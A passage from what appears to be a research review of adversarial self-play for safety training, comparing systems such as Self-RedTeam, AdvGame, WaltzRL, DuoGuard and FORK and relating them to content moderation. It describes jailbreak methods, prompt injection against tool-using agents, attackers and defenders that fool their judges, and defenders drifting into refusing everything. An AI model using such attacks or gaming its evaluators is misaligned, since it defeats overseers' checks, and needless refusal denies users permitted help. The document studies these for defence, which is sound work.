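| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.9 → 8.0 | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 → 9.4 | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
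| Llama 3.1 8B, safety removed | 47.8 → 13.8 | 99.1 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

The paper reports that self-play reduced attack success by up to 95%. This headline figure matches Llama's result on the undisguised harmful requests in WildGuardTest, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On the disguised requests in the same test, which are closer to what an evader would send, the rate fell by 60%. On every Qwen model, more than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked.

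Those tests use fixed lists of requests, but the researchers also tried three methods that adapt the attack to the model under test. One of them, PAIR, repeatedly rewrites a request in response to the model's answers. Its success rate against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, was much harder to stop. Its success rate against the 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 88% to 80%, a difference of four of the 50 harmful behaviours tested.

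Self-play alone made the models less useful. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model. On this test, the largest Qwen's win rate dropped from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues restored the win rate by mixing in 30,000 ordinary examples that the original model had answered, and the table shows the results with this addition. Scores on a test of general knowledge stayed within half a point of the originals. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about things like length and format, the four models with their safety training intact still lost between 6 and 9 points.

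The researchers also trained another copy of the 14-billion-parameter model only as a defender, with the same ordinary examples mixed in. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time against it, compared with 74.2% before training and 37.2% after self-play. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without any attacker. The rest may not all come from having an opponent that learns, because the defender-only model seems to have practised on the seeds without any rewriting, while self-play gave its defender disguised requests and 50% more training samples. Either difference could have helped even if the attacker had never improved.

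There is more direct evidence that a learning defender makes for a better attacker. Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and the self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than that attacker's. They then had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks on the fixed defender, while none accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks. An attacker can keep repeating whatever works on a fixed defender, but the same attack soon stops earning a reward when the defender is also learning.

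Self-play seems to have prevented a loss of variety more than it added variety. By a similar measure, the trained model's attacks were only about 4% more diverse than those it wrote before training.

Two other groups have tested the 7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues released. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, found that self-play had reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 69.6% to 41.1%, and Wen and colleagues found a drop from 70.1% to 44.2%. Both relative reductions are close to the one Liu and colleagues reported. But neither group could confirm the improvement on DAN, a collection of prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%, whereas Paulus and colleagues measured 36.3% both before and after self-play, and Wen and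 colleagues measured 32.7% before and 32.3% after. The groups used different judges, which may explain the disagreement. If so, the DAN improvement is not a strong result, because it depends on which judge is used.

### One model or two

Liu and colleagues used one model for both roles because this halves the memory that training needs, and because they wanted to see whether a model could find and correct its own weaknesses. But what the model learns in one role can interfere with the other. Llama refused to write the attack in 25% of a sample of its attempts, apparently because its training as a cautious chatbot carried over. The three Qwen models refused about 0.1% of the time.

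Paulus and colleagues worry about leakage in the opposite direction. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted correctly is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Their December 2025 system, AdvGame, trains the attacker and defender as separate models. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, the defender answers each version twice, and a judge picks the better of each pair. Paulus and colleagues chose pairs because language models are better at comparing two answers than at scoring one accurately.

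AdvGame also drops the zero-sum reward. If the attacker gained whatever the defender lost, it could win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Provoking gibberish is easy and teaches the defender little about safety. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting the wrong kind of answer. The defender should respond to a harmful seed with safe information on a related subject and comply with a benign one, so the attacker earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful seed or steers away from a benign one.

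AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam when Paulus and colleagues compared them on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. They also removed parts of AdvGame one at a time to see which mattered. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame, trained on numerical scores | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
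| **AdvGame, full version** | **4.7** | **8.5** | **10.3** |
| Full version, attacker not trained to win | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Full version, judge sees one answer at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Full version, no averaging of past models | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The third row comes closest to Self-RedTeam with separate models and without the zero-sum reward. Those two changes helped, mainly on WildJailbreak, but the full version added a much larger improvement. The full version's success depended most on "averaging of past models", in which a running average of each model's recent versions writes the attacks and answers during training. This smooths out sudden changes. The judge's pairwise comparisons had the second-largest effect. Training the attacker to win had the smallest effect of the three, though it still halved the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks.

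The comparison with Self-RedTeam is also uneven because AdvGame used a larger judge and far more computation. AdvGame ran on 16 graphics processors for up to 48 hours (up to 768 processor-hours), while Self-RedTeam needed 8 to 16 processor-hours on the same type of hardware. AdvGame training also reduced the share of benign but attack-like requests that Llama answered from 98.8% to 69.9%.

MAGIC, the system for which Wen and colleagues proposed the stricter equilibrium, also keeps the models separate but alternates between training the defender against a frozen attacker and training the attacker against a frozen defender. Before the game begins, the attacker is trained on thousands of example rewrites covering 20 strategies, because an ordinary chatbot often refuses the task. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, MAGIC cut successful attacks in WildGuardTest from 36.5% to 2.3%, compared with 25.5%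 for Self-RedTeam. The X-Teaming attack still succeeded on 85.4% of harmful requests when allowed ten attempts at each, down from 94.9%.

Wen and colleagues also tested what happens if the attacker stops learning, and their result differs from AdvGame's. With a frozen attacker, the defender gave in to 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 19.8% for the full system. But it answered only 81.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set of questions that merely sound dangerous, while the full system answered 94.5%. The learning attacker seems to have made this defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which moderators also need to do, but it did not make the defender harder to fool.

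### A partner instead of an opponent

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, replaced the opponent with attacks from existing datasets. In their system, WaltzRL, one model drafts an answer and a second checks whether the draft is unsafe or refuses a harmless request. If the second model finds a problem, it explains what to change and the first model tries again.

The first model earns 1 if its answer is safe and not an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The second model's main reward is the improvement it brings about,

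*R*<sub>feedback</sub> = *R*<sub>after</sub> − *R*<sub>before</sub>,

and it counts only if the second model diagnosed the draft correctly. Advice that turns a needless refusal into a good answer earns 1, and advice that spoils a good answer costs 1. Both models do well when the final answer is good, so they have no reason to work against each other.

On Llama 3.1 8B, WaltzRL reduced unsafe answers to WildJailbreak attacks from 39.0% to 4.6% and refusals of harmless but sensitive questions from 45.3% to 9.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single model reduced them to 13.2% and 11.9%, respectively. Adding a standard safety filter to that single model lowered unsafe answers to 7.3% but raised needless refusals to 20.7%, because a filter can only block. Training only the adviser while freezing the model it advises gave worse results on both measures than training both, so the two models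 benefited from learning together.

WaltzRL shows that co-evolving two models can improve safety without a trained attacker. Both models stay in use after training, so an attack has to get past both. But without an attacker to search for new tactics, the models train only on the kinds of attack already in their dataset.

### Games with a moderator as the defender

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained a safety classifier called DuoGuard, which labels text as safe or unsafe. This is much closer to a platform's moderator than a chatbot is. Its opponent is a generator that takes a labelled example and writes new text with the same label, often in another language. The two play

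min<sub>*C*</sub> max<sub>*G*</sub> E[−log *p*<sub>*C*</sub>(*y* | *x*)] − *β* KL(*G*, *G*<sub>0</sub>),

where *C* is the classifier, *G* the generator, *x* the new text and *y* its label. The first term is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The second penalizes the generator for moving away from its original version *G*<sub>0</sub>, and *β* sets the size of the penalty.

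Deng and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium and that, for a suitable *β*, each round of updates shrinks the remaining distance to it by at least a fixed proportion, as in the earlier emoji example. The proof assumes that each player can choose any probability distribution, which real neural networks cannot do.

In the practical version, the generator writes eight new texts for each seed, and the classifier labels them. The researchers add the texts that the classifier mislabels to the training data and retrain it from scratch. They also train the generator to favor the kind of text that fooled the classifier.

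The finished classifier, DuoGuard, has only 0.5 billion parameters. Deng and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, a Meta safety model 16 times as large. They used F1, a score that is high only if a classifier catches most harmful text and most of what it flags is harmful. DuoGuard averaged 74.9 across six English tests, and Llama Guard 3 averaged 63.4. DuoGuard also took 16 milliseconds per text, compared with 59 for Llama Guard 3. This speed matters to a platform that needs a fast model for its first check.

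DuoGuard's lead over Llama Guard varies widely between the tests. It did worse than Llama Guard on two of them, and more than 60% of its average lead comes from a single test, on which it scored 91.7 to Llama Guard's 48.5.

It is also unclear how much the contest itself contributed. The original data were 81% English, while 87% of the first round's new texts were in French, German or Spanish, and performance in those languages improved the most. More text in a language would help a classifier even if nobody had selected it for being difficult.

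DuoGuard's training depends on the generator preserving each seed's label. If the generator turns a hateful seed into a harmless sentence and the classifier correctly calls it safe, the program counts this as a mistake and trains the classifier to flag harmless text. The researchers give the generator separate instructions for safe and unsafe seeds and filter its output, but the risk remains. When GPT-3 was used to search for statements that would fool HateBERT, a smaller share of its output was toxic.

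An older system, Nash-Detect, deals with fake reviews. *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets a spammer that mixes several strategies against a detector that combines several methods. There are five of each, according to *Nash Detect* (Dou, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the notes to the program's code. In each round, the program picks one of the spammer's strategies, runs the detector, and uses the result to adjust how often the spammer uses each strategy and how the detector combines its methods.

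Nash-Detect scores the attacker and defender by the practical effect of the spam. The defender therefore learns to catch the few fake reviews that influence people, even if it misses a hundred that influence nobody. Its detectors also look at behaviour and at the links between accounts and reviews, which a spammer can't alter by choosing different words.

The researchers found that the resulting detector did better than the worst case the spammer could create. However, the spammer can only mix the five strategies it starts with. In the two-disguise game, this would mean that Nash-Detect looks for the best way to divide attention between disguises A and B, and the spammer can never invent disguise C. Self-RedTeam's attacker might invent one, because it writes its own text.

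### From refusing requests to judging posts

The benign seeds are the part of chatbot training that would help a platform most. An attacker that also makes permitted posts look suspicious would train the moderator to tell them from forbidden ones instead of flagging every odd wording. MAGIC's results suggest that a learning attacker helps with this.

But the attacker would need a different test of success. An attacker can get a harmful answer from a chatbot only if the chatbot can interpret the request, so disguising the request too heavily makes the attack fail even without a defence. On a platform, the message only has to make sense to other people, so training an evader requires a third participant that stands in for them. Self-RedTeam's reward for keeping the seed's intent is too weak for this purpose, because an advertisement for pills that turned into an unrelated insult would still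 count as harmful even though it no longer advertised the pills.

It is also harder to tell who has won. When a chatbot explains how to commit a crime, the judge can read the explanation, however innocent the request looked. A post produces no such evidence, so the judge has to decide whether the post itself breaks the rules, which is the question the moderator was supposed to answer. DuoGuard avoids this by reusing the seed's label, which is correct only if it still fits the rewritten text.

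The safety theorem doesn't apply to content moderation, because it relies on a fallback that never scores below zero. A chatbot can meet that condition by refusing a benign request, since the judge gives it credit for a harmless answer. A platform gets no such credit for removing a permitted post, so removing everything would score below zero whenever the attacker sent permitted posts. Without such a fallback, an equilibrium can give a platform at most the best available balance between removing permitted posts and missing prohibited ones.

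The proportion of harmful content also differs between self-play and a real platform. Self-RedTeam trains on equal numbers of harmful and benign seeds. If a moderator trained on such a mixture catches 95% of forbidden posts and wrongly flags 5% of permitted ones, 95% of its flags are correct in training. On a platform where 1% of posts break the rules, only about 16% would be correct. The platform would have to raise the threshold for flagging posts after training, or penalize false positives far more heavily during training.

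Finally, an attacker that only rewrites text can't buy accounts, wait for a ban to expire or move its followers to another site. Nash-Detect comes closer to this kind of evasion because its detectors use behaviour, but its spammer has only five strategies. A moderator that catches every rewritten text in self-play could therefore still fail to stop a spammer who can buy new accounts for ten cents each.

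## How self-play can fail while appearing to succeed

The usual sign of progress in self-play is a falling attack success rate. The rate falls when the defender gets better at recognizing attacks. But it also falls if the defender starts refusing everything, if the attacker gets worse, or if the attacker keeps repeating a trick that the defender already knows.

### An equilibrium where the defender refuses everything

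Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender. According to the theorem behind it, a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every request safely. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) show in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that such a defender can still be useless.

Their argument uses the theorem's scores, which are −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for a safe and helpful answer. Suppose the attacker sends only harmful requests, for which no safe answer scores above 0. A defender that refuses everything scores 0 and can't do better. The attacker can't do better either, because this defender scores 0 on any request. Neither side gains by changing strategy alone, so they are at an equilibrium.

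A perfect defender, which refuses harmful requests and answers benign ones as helpfully as possible, also scores 0 against the same attacker. This pairing is an equilibrium too, because the attacker has no reason to send benign requests, which would only raise the defender's score. The two defenders behave differently only on benign requests, which the attacker never sends.

The same thing can happen to a moderator. Suppose it scores −1 for each forbidden post it leaves up, 0 for each post it removes and 1 for each permitted post it leaves up. If the evader writes only forbidden posts, a moderator that removes everything gets the same score as a perfect one. The evader's attack success rate would be zero, but on a real platform the moderator would also remove every permitted post.

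Liu and colleagues, who built Self-RedTeam, have a good reply, because the rewards they used in practice penalize refusing benign requests. With equal weights, a defender that always refuses earns 2 points on a harmful request and 0 on a benign one. The attacker gains when the defender scores low, so it would switch to benign requests, and the defender would then earn 2 points by answering them. Always refusing is therefore not an equilibrium of the game they trained on.

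However, this reply weakens the theorem. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues give examples of the limits they place on the players' strategies, including a rule that the defender must not refuse benign requests, and they state that the theorem still applies "verbatim". But the proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which this rule forbids. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses harmful requests and safely answers benign ones, but that requires assuming that some available model can tell the two apart.

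Penalizing refusals also doesn't stop a model from drifting towards them. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning from self-play, Llama 3.1 8B answered 52.8% of suspicious-looking benign requests, compared with 93.6% for the full system. The full system also trained on ordinary examples, which may explain some of the difference.

The size of the penalty also matters for a moderator. Suppose half the posts in training are forbidden, and the evader disguises them so well that the moderator can't tell them from permitted ones. If the penalty is 1 for a missed post and *c* for a wrongful removal, the average penalty per post is 0.5 for leaving everything up and 0.5*c* for removing everything, so removing everything is better whenever *c* is below 1. On a platform where only 1% of posts are forbidden, removing everything would be worse once *c* exceeded about 0.01. A balanced training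 mixture therefore makes removing everything look much better than it would be on such a platform.

The simplest safeguard is to report both the attack success rate and how the defender responds to harmless requests. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand interference with its internal activity. Latent adversarial training almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama, but the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

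### A model that stops challenging itself

La Malfa and colleagues also object to using one model in both roles. Let π(*x*) be the probability that the model, as attacker, writes the request *x*, and π(*y* | *x*) the probability that it gives the answer *y* as defender. If *r* is the defender's score and ∇ stands for the change in the model's parameters that most increases a quantity, the combined update is

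E[*r*(*x*, *y*) (∇ log π(*y* | *x*) − ∇ log π(*x*))].

When the defence succeeds, *r* is positive, and the update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. When the attack succeeds, *r* is negative, and the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Each of these changes is sensible on its own, but they all affect the same parameters. Teaching the model to avoid harmful text as a defender may also make it worse at writing attacks. It could then handle its own attacks well mainly because they have become weak, which La Malfa and colleagues call self-consistency.

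The formula shows only that the two halves can interfere with each other. It leaves out the instructions that tell the model which role to play, and a model can learn to behave differently under different instructions. A larger model probably has more capacity to keep the roles separate.

La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the original model and trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, one for attacking and one for defending. Training the defender then affects how the attacker writes only by changing which attacks succeed. The largest adapter setup for the 14-billion-parameter model added about 250 million parameters, less than 2% of the total, and trained in about five hours on three graphics processors.

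The table compares ABS with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5 models. All figures are percentages, and lower is better in the three attack columns.

| Model | Version | WildGuardTest attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | DAN attacks that succeed | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Original | 28.2 | 94.9 | 67.7 | 96.0 | 74.5 |
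| | Self-RedTeam | 23.4 | 88.5 | 60.3 | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| | ABS | 12.2 | 72.1 | 32.0 | 95.2 | 73.8 |
| 7B | Original | 27.9 | 89.7 | 61.3 | 91.2 | 85.0 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 17.8 | 72.6 | 42.3 | 88.8 | 81.8 |
| | ABS | 16.9 | 75.6 | 38.3 | 88.4 | 84.7 |
| 14B | Original | 14.6 | 84.5 | 64.7 | 98.4 | 87.4 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 11.6 | 66.1 | 46.7 | 96.8 | 87.8 |
| | ABS | 13.1 | 70.6 | 44.6 | 96.8 | 87.4 |

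ABS was clearly safer on the smallest model, but the results were mixed on the other two. This fits the idea that larger models can keep the roles apart without adapters.

The comparison may also understate Self-RedTeam's effectiveness. On the 7-billion-parameter model, La Malfa and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam reduced successful WildJailbreak attacks by about a fifth, while its developers and two outside groups found reductions of around two-fifths. The ABS paper gives two figures for the share of harmless XSTest questions its 7-billion-parameter model answered, 88.4% and 91.5%. Only the second supports its claim that ABS did better than the original model on this test.

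Separate tests of the attackers are more favourable to ABS. La Malfa and colleagues had each attacker disguise 100 harmful requests, sent them to the original model, and used GPT-5.4 to judge the answers. Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 18% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 9% at 7 billion, compared with 35% and 24% for the ABS attackers. In cross-play, where each system's attacker faced the other's defender, Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes, while the ABS attackers succeeded 17% of the time at 3 billion and 18% at 7 billion.

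The paper summarizes these gaps as around 15% against the original model and 10% in cross-play. These are percentage points, but in relative terms the ABS attackers succeeded two to three times as often.

The test against the original model is better evidence about the attackers than cross-play is, because both attackers faced the same target. In cross-play, a weak Self-RedTeam defender would produce the same gap as a strong ABS attacker. Some of the gap at 3 billion parameters also arose because Self-RedTeam's attacker often wrote advice on improving a request instead of the request itself. This happened much less at 7 billion parameters, so the gap between 9% and 24% is the best evidence that sharing a model weakens the attacker.

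A platform can avoid this problem by training its moderator against a separate attacker model, as in DuoGuard, but a separate attacker can also get stuck.

### Attackers that repeat one trick

A scammer needs only one trick that works, but an attacker used to train a defender has to find many, because the defender learns little from seeing the same trick again. Liu and colleagues found that training against a defender that also learns kept their attacker from relying on a single tactic. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that this effect can fade.

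Tava's attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests in every iteration, and its only reward was for success. The experiment compared a fixed defender with one that Tava retrained after every second iteration. In a third version, the defender was retrained and the attacker learned at half the normal rate. Tava measured diversity by the average distance in meaning between attacks written for the same request,

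diversity retained = average distance now / average distance before training.

| Version | Diversity retained after 12 iterations | After 24 | Attacks that succeed after 12 iterations | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Retrained defender | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Retrained defender, slower attacker | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

(The success rates are for attacks on the original defender, so that the versions are comparable.)

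Retraining the defender delayed the loss of diversity by about six iterations but didn't prevent it. In the last four iterations, 83% to 88% of the attacks on the retrained defender began with the same four words. Anyone looking only at the success rate would have thought the attacker was still improving.

Tava traces the loss mainly to the reward. The attacker earns as much for the hundredth copy of a successful trick as for a new trick that works equally well, so the reward doesn't favour looking for new ones. Even in the first iteration, successful attacks resembled one another more than attacks in general did, and new attacks that resembled earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. Training on successes therefore kept pushing the attacker towards what had already worked. In the last six iterations, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time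 and the others 52%. The attacker was abandoning methods that worked about half the time, and the defender was losing the chance to train against them.

These results come from one run of each version. Two runs had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16. Attacks also grew longer during training, which explains part of the measured loss of diversity. The defender's updates were small, so about 60% of attacks on the retrained defender still succeeded at the end. A defender that learned faster might have forced the attacker to keep changing, which could be why Liu and colleagues saw more lasting variety.

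*Active Attacks* (2025) proposes a stronger remedy. The method periodically retrains the target on attacks already found, so that they stop earning rewards, and resets the attacker to its original state. Tava's results suggest that the reset matters, because retraining the defender alone only delayed the failure. Another possibility is to reward attacks for differing from one another. Tava recommends testing this but kept the novelty reward at zero throughout the experiment.

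### Attackers that fool the judge

An attacker can also earn rewards without producing a real attack. In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a text generator only for evading a detector, and human annotators judged just 9.6% of its output toxic.

If a platform labelled 1,000 texts like these as toxic and retrained its moderator on them, about 904 of the labels would be wrong. DuoGuard's training risks the same error whenever its generator writes a text that no longer fits its label.

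To prevent this, Self-RedTeam rewards the attacker for keeping a request's intent, but giving up that reward may still be easier than writing a faithful attack. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker continued to win, but the share of its rewrites that kept the original intent fell to about 60%.

A defender can exploit the judge too, by learning to write answers that the judge mistakenly labels safe. To check for this, Liu and colleagues trained a defender with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. This defender did better than the original on eight of 11 measures. They also tested their models with attacks that other judges scored, and the models resisted more attacks than before training.

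Their remaining check is weaker. They report that Self-RedTeam improved on all four tests that use predefined labels, but in their own results Llama got slightly worse on one of them, StrongREJECT, falling from 97.1% to 95.8% safe responses. On DAN, another of the four, two outside groups found almost no improvement.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. For moderation, people should also read a sample of the supposed successes without seeing the original messages.

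### Defenders that forget old attacks

A defender that trains only against the newest attacker may lose its ability to stop older ones. The simulated spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues did this repeatedly.

The earlier game with disguises A, B and C shows why such a failure is easy to miss. Suppose the evader switches to C and the platform retrains its moderator only on recent posts, so it checks only for C. In a test against the newest evader, the moderator lets through just 10% of disguised posts. But an evader who goes back to A gets 80% of posts through, and one who goes back to B gets 90%.

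The standard remedy is to save old opponents and keep training against them. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) presents a general method for this called policy-space response oracles. A "policy" is a strategy, and an "oracle" is a newly trained response to the other side's strategies.

Each side starts with one saved strategy. The program plays every saved attacker against every saved defender and records the results in a table. From the table it calculates how often each side should use each of its saved strategies. It then trains a new attacker against that mixture of defenders, and a new defender against that mixture of attackers. It saves both and repeats the process.

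The mixture determines the kind of training. Putting all the weight on the newest saved opponent gives the endless chase between A and B. Putting it all on the opponent that is still learning gives ordinary simultaneous training, as in Self-RedTeam. Equal weights give fictitious play, an older method in which each side responds to its opponent's whole history. The program can also use the Nash equilibrium of the table as the mixture. In a finite two-player zero-sum game with exact best responses, this eventually reaches an equilibrium of the full game.

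In the game with only A and B, this takes two rounds. Suppose the evader starts with A and the moderator starts by watching for A. The evader's best response is B, so it adds B to its pool. Because the evader now prefers B, the moderator adds watching for B to its pool. Both pools are now complete, and their equilibrium is the one calculated earlier, in which half the posts survive.

Lanctot and colleagues tested a parallel version of the method on laser tag, a game in which two agents move around a map and score by hitting each other with light beams. They trained several pairs of agents separately, then had agents from different pairs play each other. The proportional loss is (*D* − *O*)/*D*, where *D* is the average reward when agents play their training partners and *O* is the average when they play agents from other pairs.

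On the smallest map, agents that had trained only with each other lost 34.2% of their reward when they met unfamiliar ones. Training against a pool cut the loss to 5.5%. On the largest map, it cut the loss from 71.7% to 15.0%. But in a game about gathering apples, where the agents hardly needed to respond to each other, there was almost no loss even without the pool. These results show that agents can become too dependent on their training partners. This problem is related to forgetting, but the results don't test forgetting directly.

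The benefit also depended partly on using the whole pool after training. On the smallest map, the newest agent alone lost 14.7% and the mixture lost 5.5%, but on the largest map the newest agent did slightly better than the mixture. So a platform that trains against a pool but runs only its latest moderator may lose some of the protection.

Large pools require a lot of testing. A pool of 20 attackers and 20 defenders has 400 pairings, and adding one of each creates another 41. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a less demanding kind of memory for AI agents, which saves past attacks and condenses them into written rules that the agent consults. Recalling past attacks without the rules more than halved the success rates of two kinds of attack, and the full memory reduced them to 17.8% and 7.8%. But in another test, a set of 14 such rules raised the share of harmless tasks that the agent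 refused from 0% to 5.1%.

Training against old attacks could cause similar mistakes in moderation, because the way people use words changes. A moderator that still trains against evaders from years ago may keep treating "unalive" as suspicious after it has become an ordinary word. The platform should therefore keep its old evaders but regularly check whether the labels on their posts are still correct.

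## Whether training loops settle or keep escalating

A training loop can settle in three senses. The attack success rate can fall and stay low. The strategies can stop changing because neither side can find an improvement, as at a Nash equilibrium. Or the defender can become hard to beat even for attackers that took no part in the training. A platform mostly needs the third, because the people who evade its moderation are not part of any training loop it runs.

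The two-disguise game shows how much the three can differ. If the moderator always stays one step ahead, 15% of messages survive, but both sides switch forever. The equilibrium is stable, but half the messages survive, and more get through once someone outside the game invents disguise C.

The defender's own training measurements can be even more misleading. In Tava's experiment, the retrained defender eventually favoured the correct answer more strongly than the original model did on all of the last 20 training pairs in each update. About 60% of attacks still succeeded at the end, because the attacker was producing examples different from those the defender had learned.

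### Freezing one side

When both sides learn, a change in the success rate could come from either of them. Researchers can separate the two effects by stopping one side from learning. *EvoHarmBench* does this only for the moderators. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) does it for each side separately and compares the results with a run in which both sides learn.

The CoDeL system protects AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or banking software. Agents read web pages, messages and files written by strangers, and an instruction hidden in one of these can lead an agent to do something its user never asked for. The defender is the agent's own model, which has 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacker is a larger language model guided by a search program that records what has worked on each task and focuses on variations of it.

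After each round, the researchers train the defender on the attacks that got through. The defender gets 2 points for recognizing and refusing a hidden instruction and loses 8 for obeying one. It also gets 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting a step. Refusing the instruction but dropping the task therefore scores −0.5, while refusing it and continuing the task scores 3.2.

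| Which side learns | Attack success at the start | Attack success later |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% after ten rounds |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, then 0% by the end |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The last row shows that the attacker can learn, so the fall in the first row means only that the defender improved faster.

The defender in the second row, which trained on a fixed set of attacks, had the best training curve but turned out worse. On held-out tasks, attacks succeeded against it 9.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the defender that trained against a learning attacker. Its training settled because it had run out of things to learn from the fixed attacks, so the settling wasn't useful.

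Even the 3.2% does not show that the loop reached an equilibrium. Yang and colleagues end training early if the success rate stays below 5% for five rounds, so a run can stop before the attacker finds better attacks. The attacker also gets only 15 attempts per task in each round, and its underlying language model never changes. A stricter test would freeze the final defender and let the attacker search against it for another ten rounds. Yang and colleagues did freeze a defender, but it seems to have been an early one, since attacks on it already succeeded 27% of the time at the start.

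They did test CoDeL's finished defender against two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence they face. These attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for the best competing defence. CoDeL's rates were lower, but still higher than its training curve would have suggested. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Under Pressure* that defences often weaken when a new attacker adapts to them.

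An outside attacker that does not adapt is a much easier test for a defence. *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks developed against unprotected models on the same models with a defence added. For one model, success rates fell from between 40 and 59% to 8.1% or less. The test does not show whether an attacker who knew about the defence could find new attacks that worked.

### Playing old versions against new ones

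Cross-play, which pits saved checkpoints against each other, can show more than freezing can. Suppose attacks succeed 60% of the time early in training and 20% of the time at the end. At least four explanations fit those two numbers, and the invented figures below show how cross-play would distinguish them.

| What happened during training | Early attacker against late defender | Late attacker against early defender |
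|---|---|---|
| Only the defender improved | 20% | 60% |
| The attacker got worse | 60% | 20% |
| Both improved | 5% | 80% |
| Each adapted only to the other's latest tactic | 70% | 70% |

A defender can look better than it is when the attacker merely stops improving. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), an attacker model hides weaknesses in computer code and a defender model looks for them. The defender's reward keeps rising after the attacker stops improving, so the researchers measure progress against an outside attacker and past opponents, neither of which gets weaker when the current attacker stalls.

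Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran a full cross-play test in *FORK*. FORK is a guardrail, a separate model that approves or rejects each action an agent proposes. During training, a language model reviews each round and revises two written lists, rules for the guardrail and tactics for the attacker, without changing the models' parameters. Each training case pairs a harmful goal with a legitimate one in the same simulated setting, and a program checks which goals the agent carried out.

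After four updates to each side, the researchers tested every attacker against every guardrail. Averaged over the attackers, attacks succeeded 51.0% of the time against the initial guardrail, 36.5% against the first update and 32.7% against the second. The last two guardrails did no better, with averages between 32.7% and 37.5%.

Yet each new attacker did better against the guardrail it faced, with success rising from 35.9% to 37.5%, from 31.2% to 35.9%, and from 37.5% to 39.1%. With only 65 training cases, these gains amount to one, three and one extra successes, so chance could explain any of them. No attacker was the strongest against every guardrail, as we would expect if the contest were partly cyclic. The strategies were still changing, although the overall success rate had roughly settled at about a third of attacks.

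Man and colleagues chose to deploy the third guardrail instead of the newest because it had the lowest average and the lowest worst case. A platform that always runs its latest moderator would not have chosen it.

All these figures come from a single run and the cases used in training. A test on new tasks with a different attacker gave a similar result, 31.1%, compared with 95.0% for an unprotected agent, so the guardrail had not just memorized the training cases. But the test attacker adapted only within each attempt, and an attacker trained against the finished guardrail might do better.

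Co-evolution accounts for a small part of the improvement. The guardrail cut attack success from 95.0% to 39.3% before it had learned any rules, and the learned rules lowered it another 8.2 points, to 31.1%. Training against an attacker that never improved lowered it to 35.8%. Moving the finished rules to a stronger guardrail model cut the rate from 31.1% to 22.1%, a larger drop than the rules had produced.

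### What a refusal gives away

FORK's attacker reads every message the guardrail sends when it rejects an action. This makes it possible to measure how much those messages help the attacker, which was hard to measure in the earlier discussion of how much platforms should tell users about removals.

| Message after a rejection | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
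| Fixed refusal, no learned rules | 30.3% | 58.6% |
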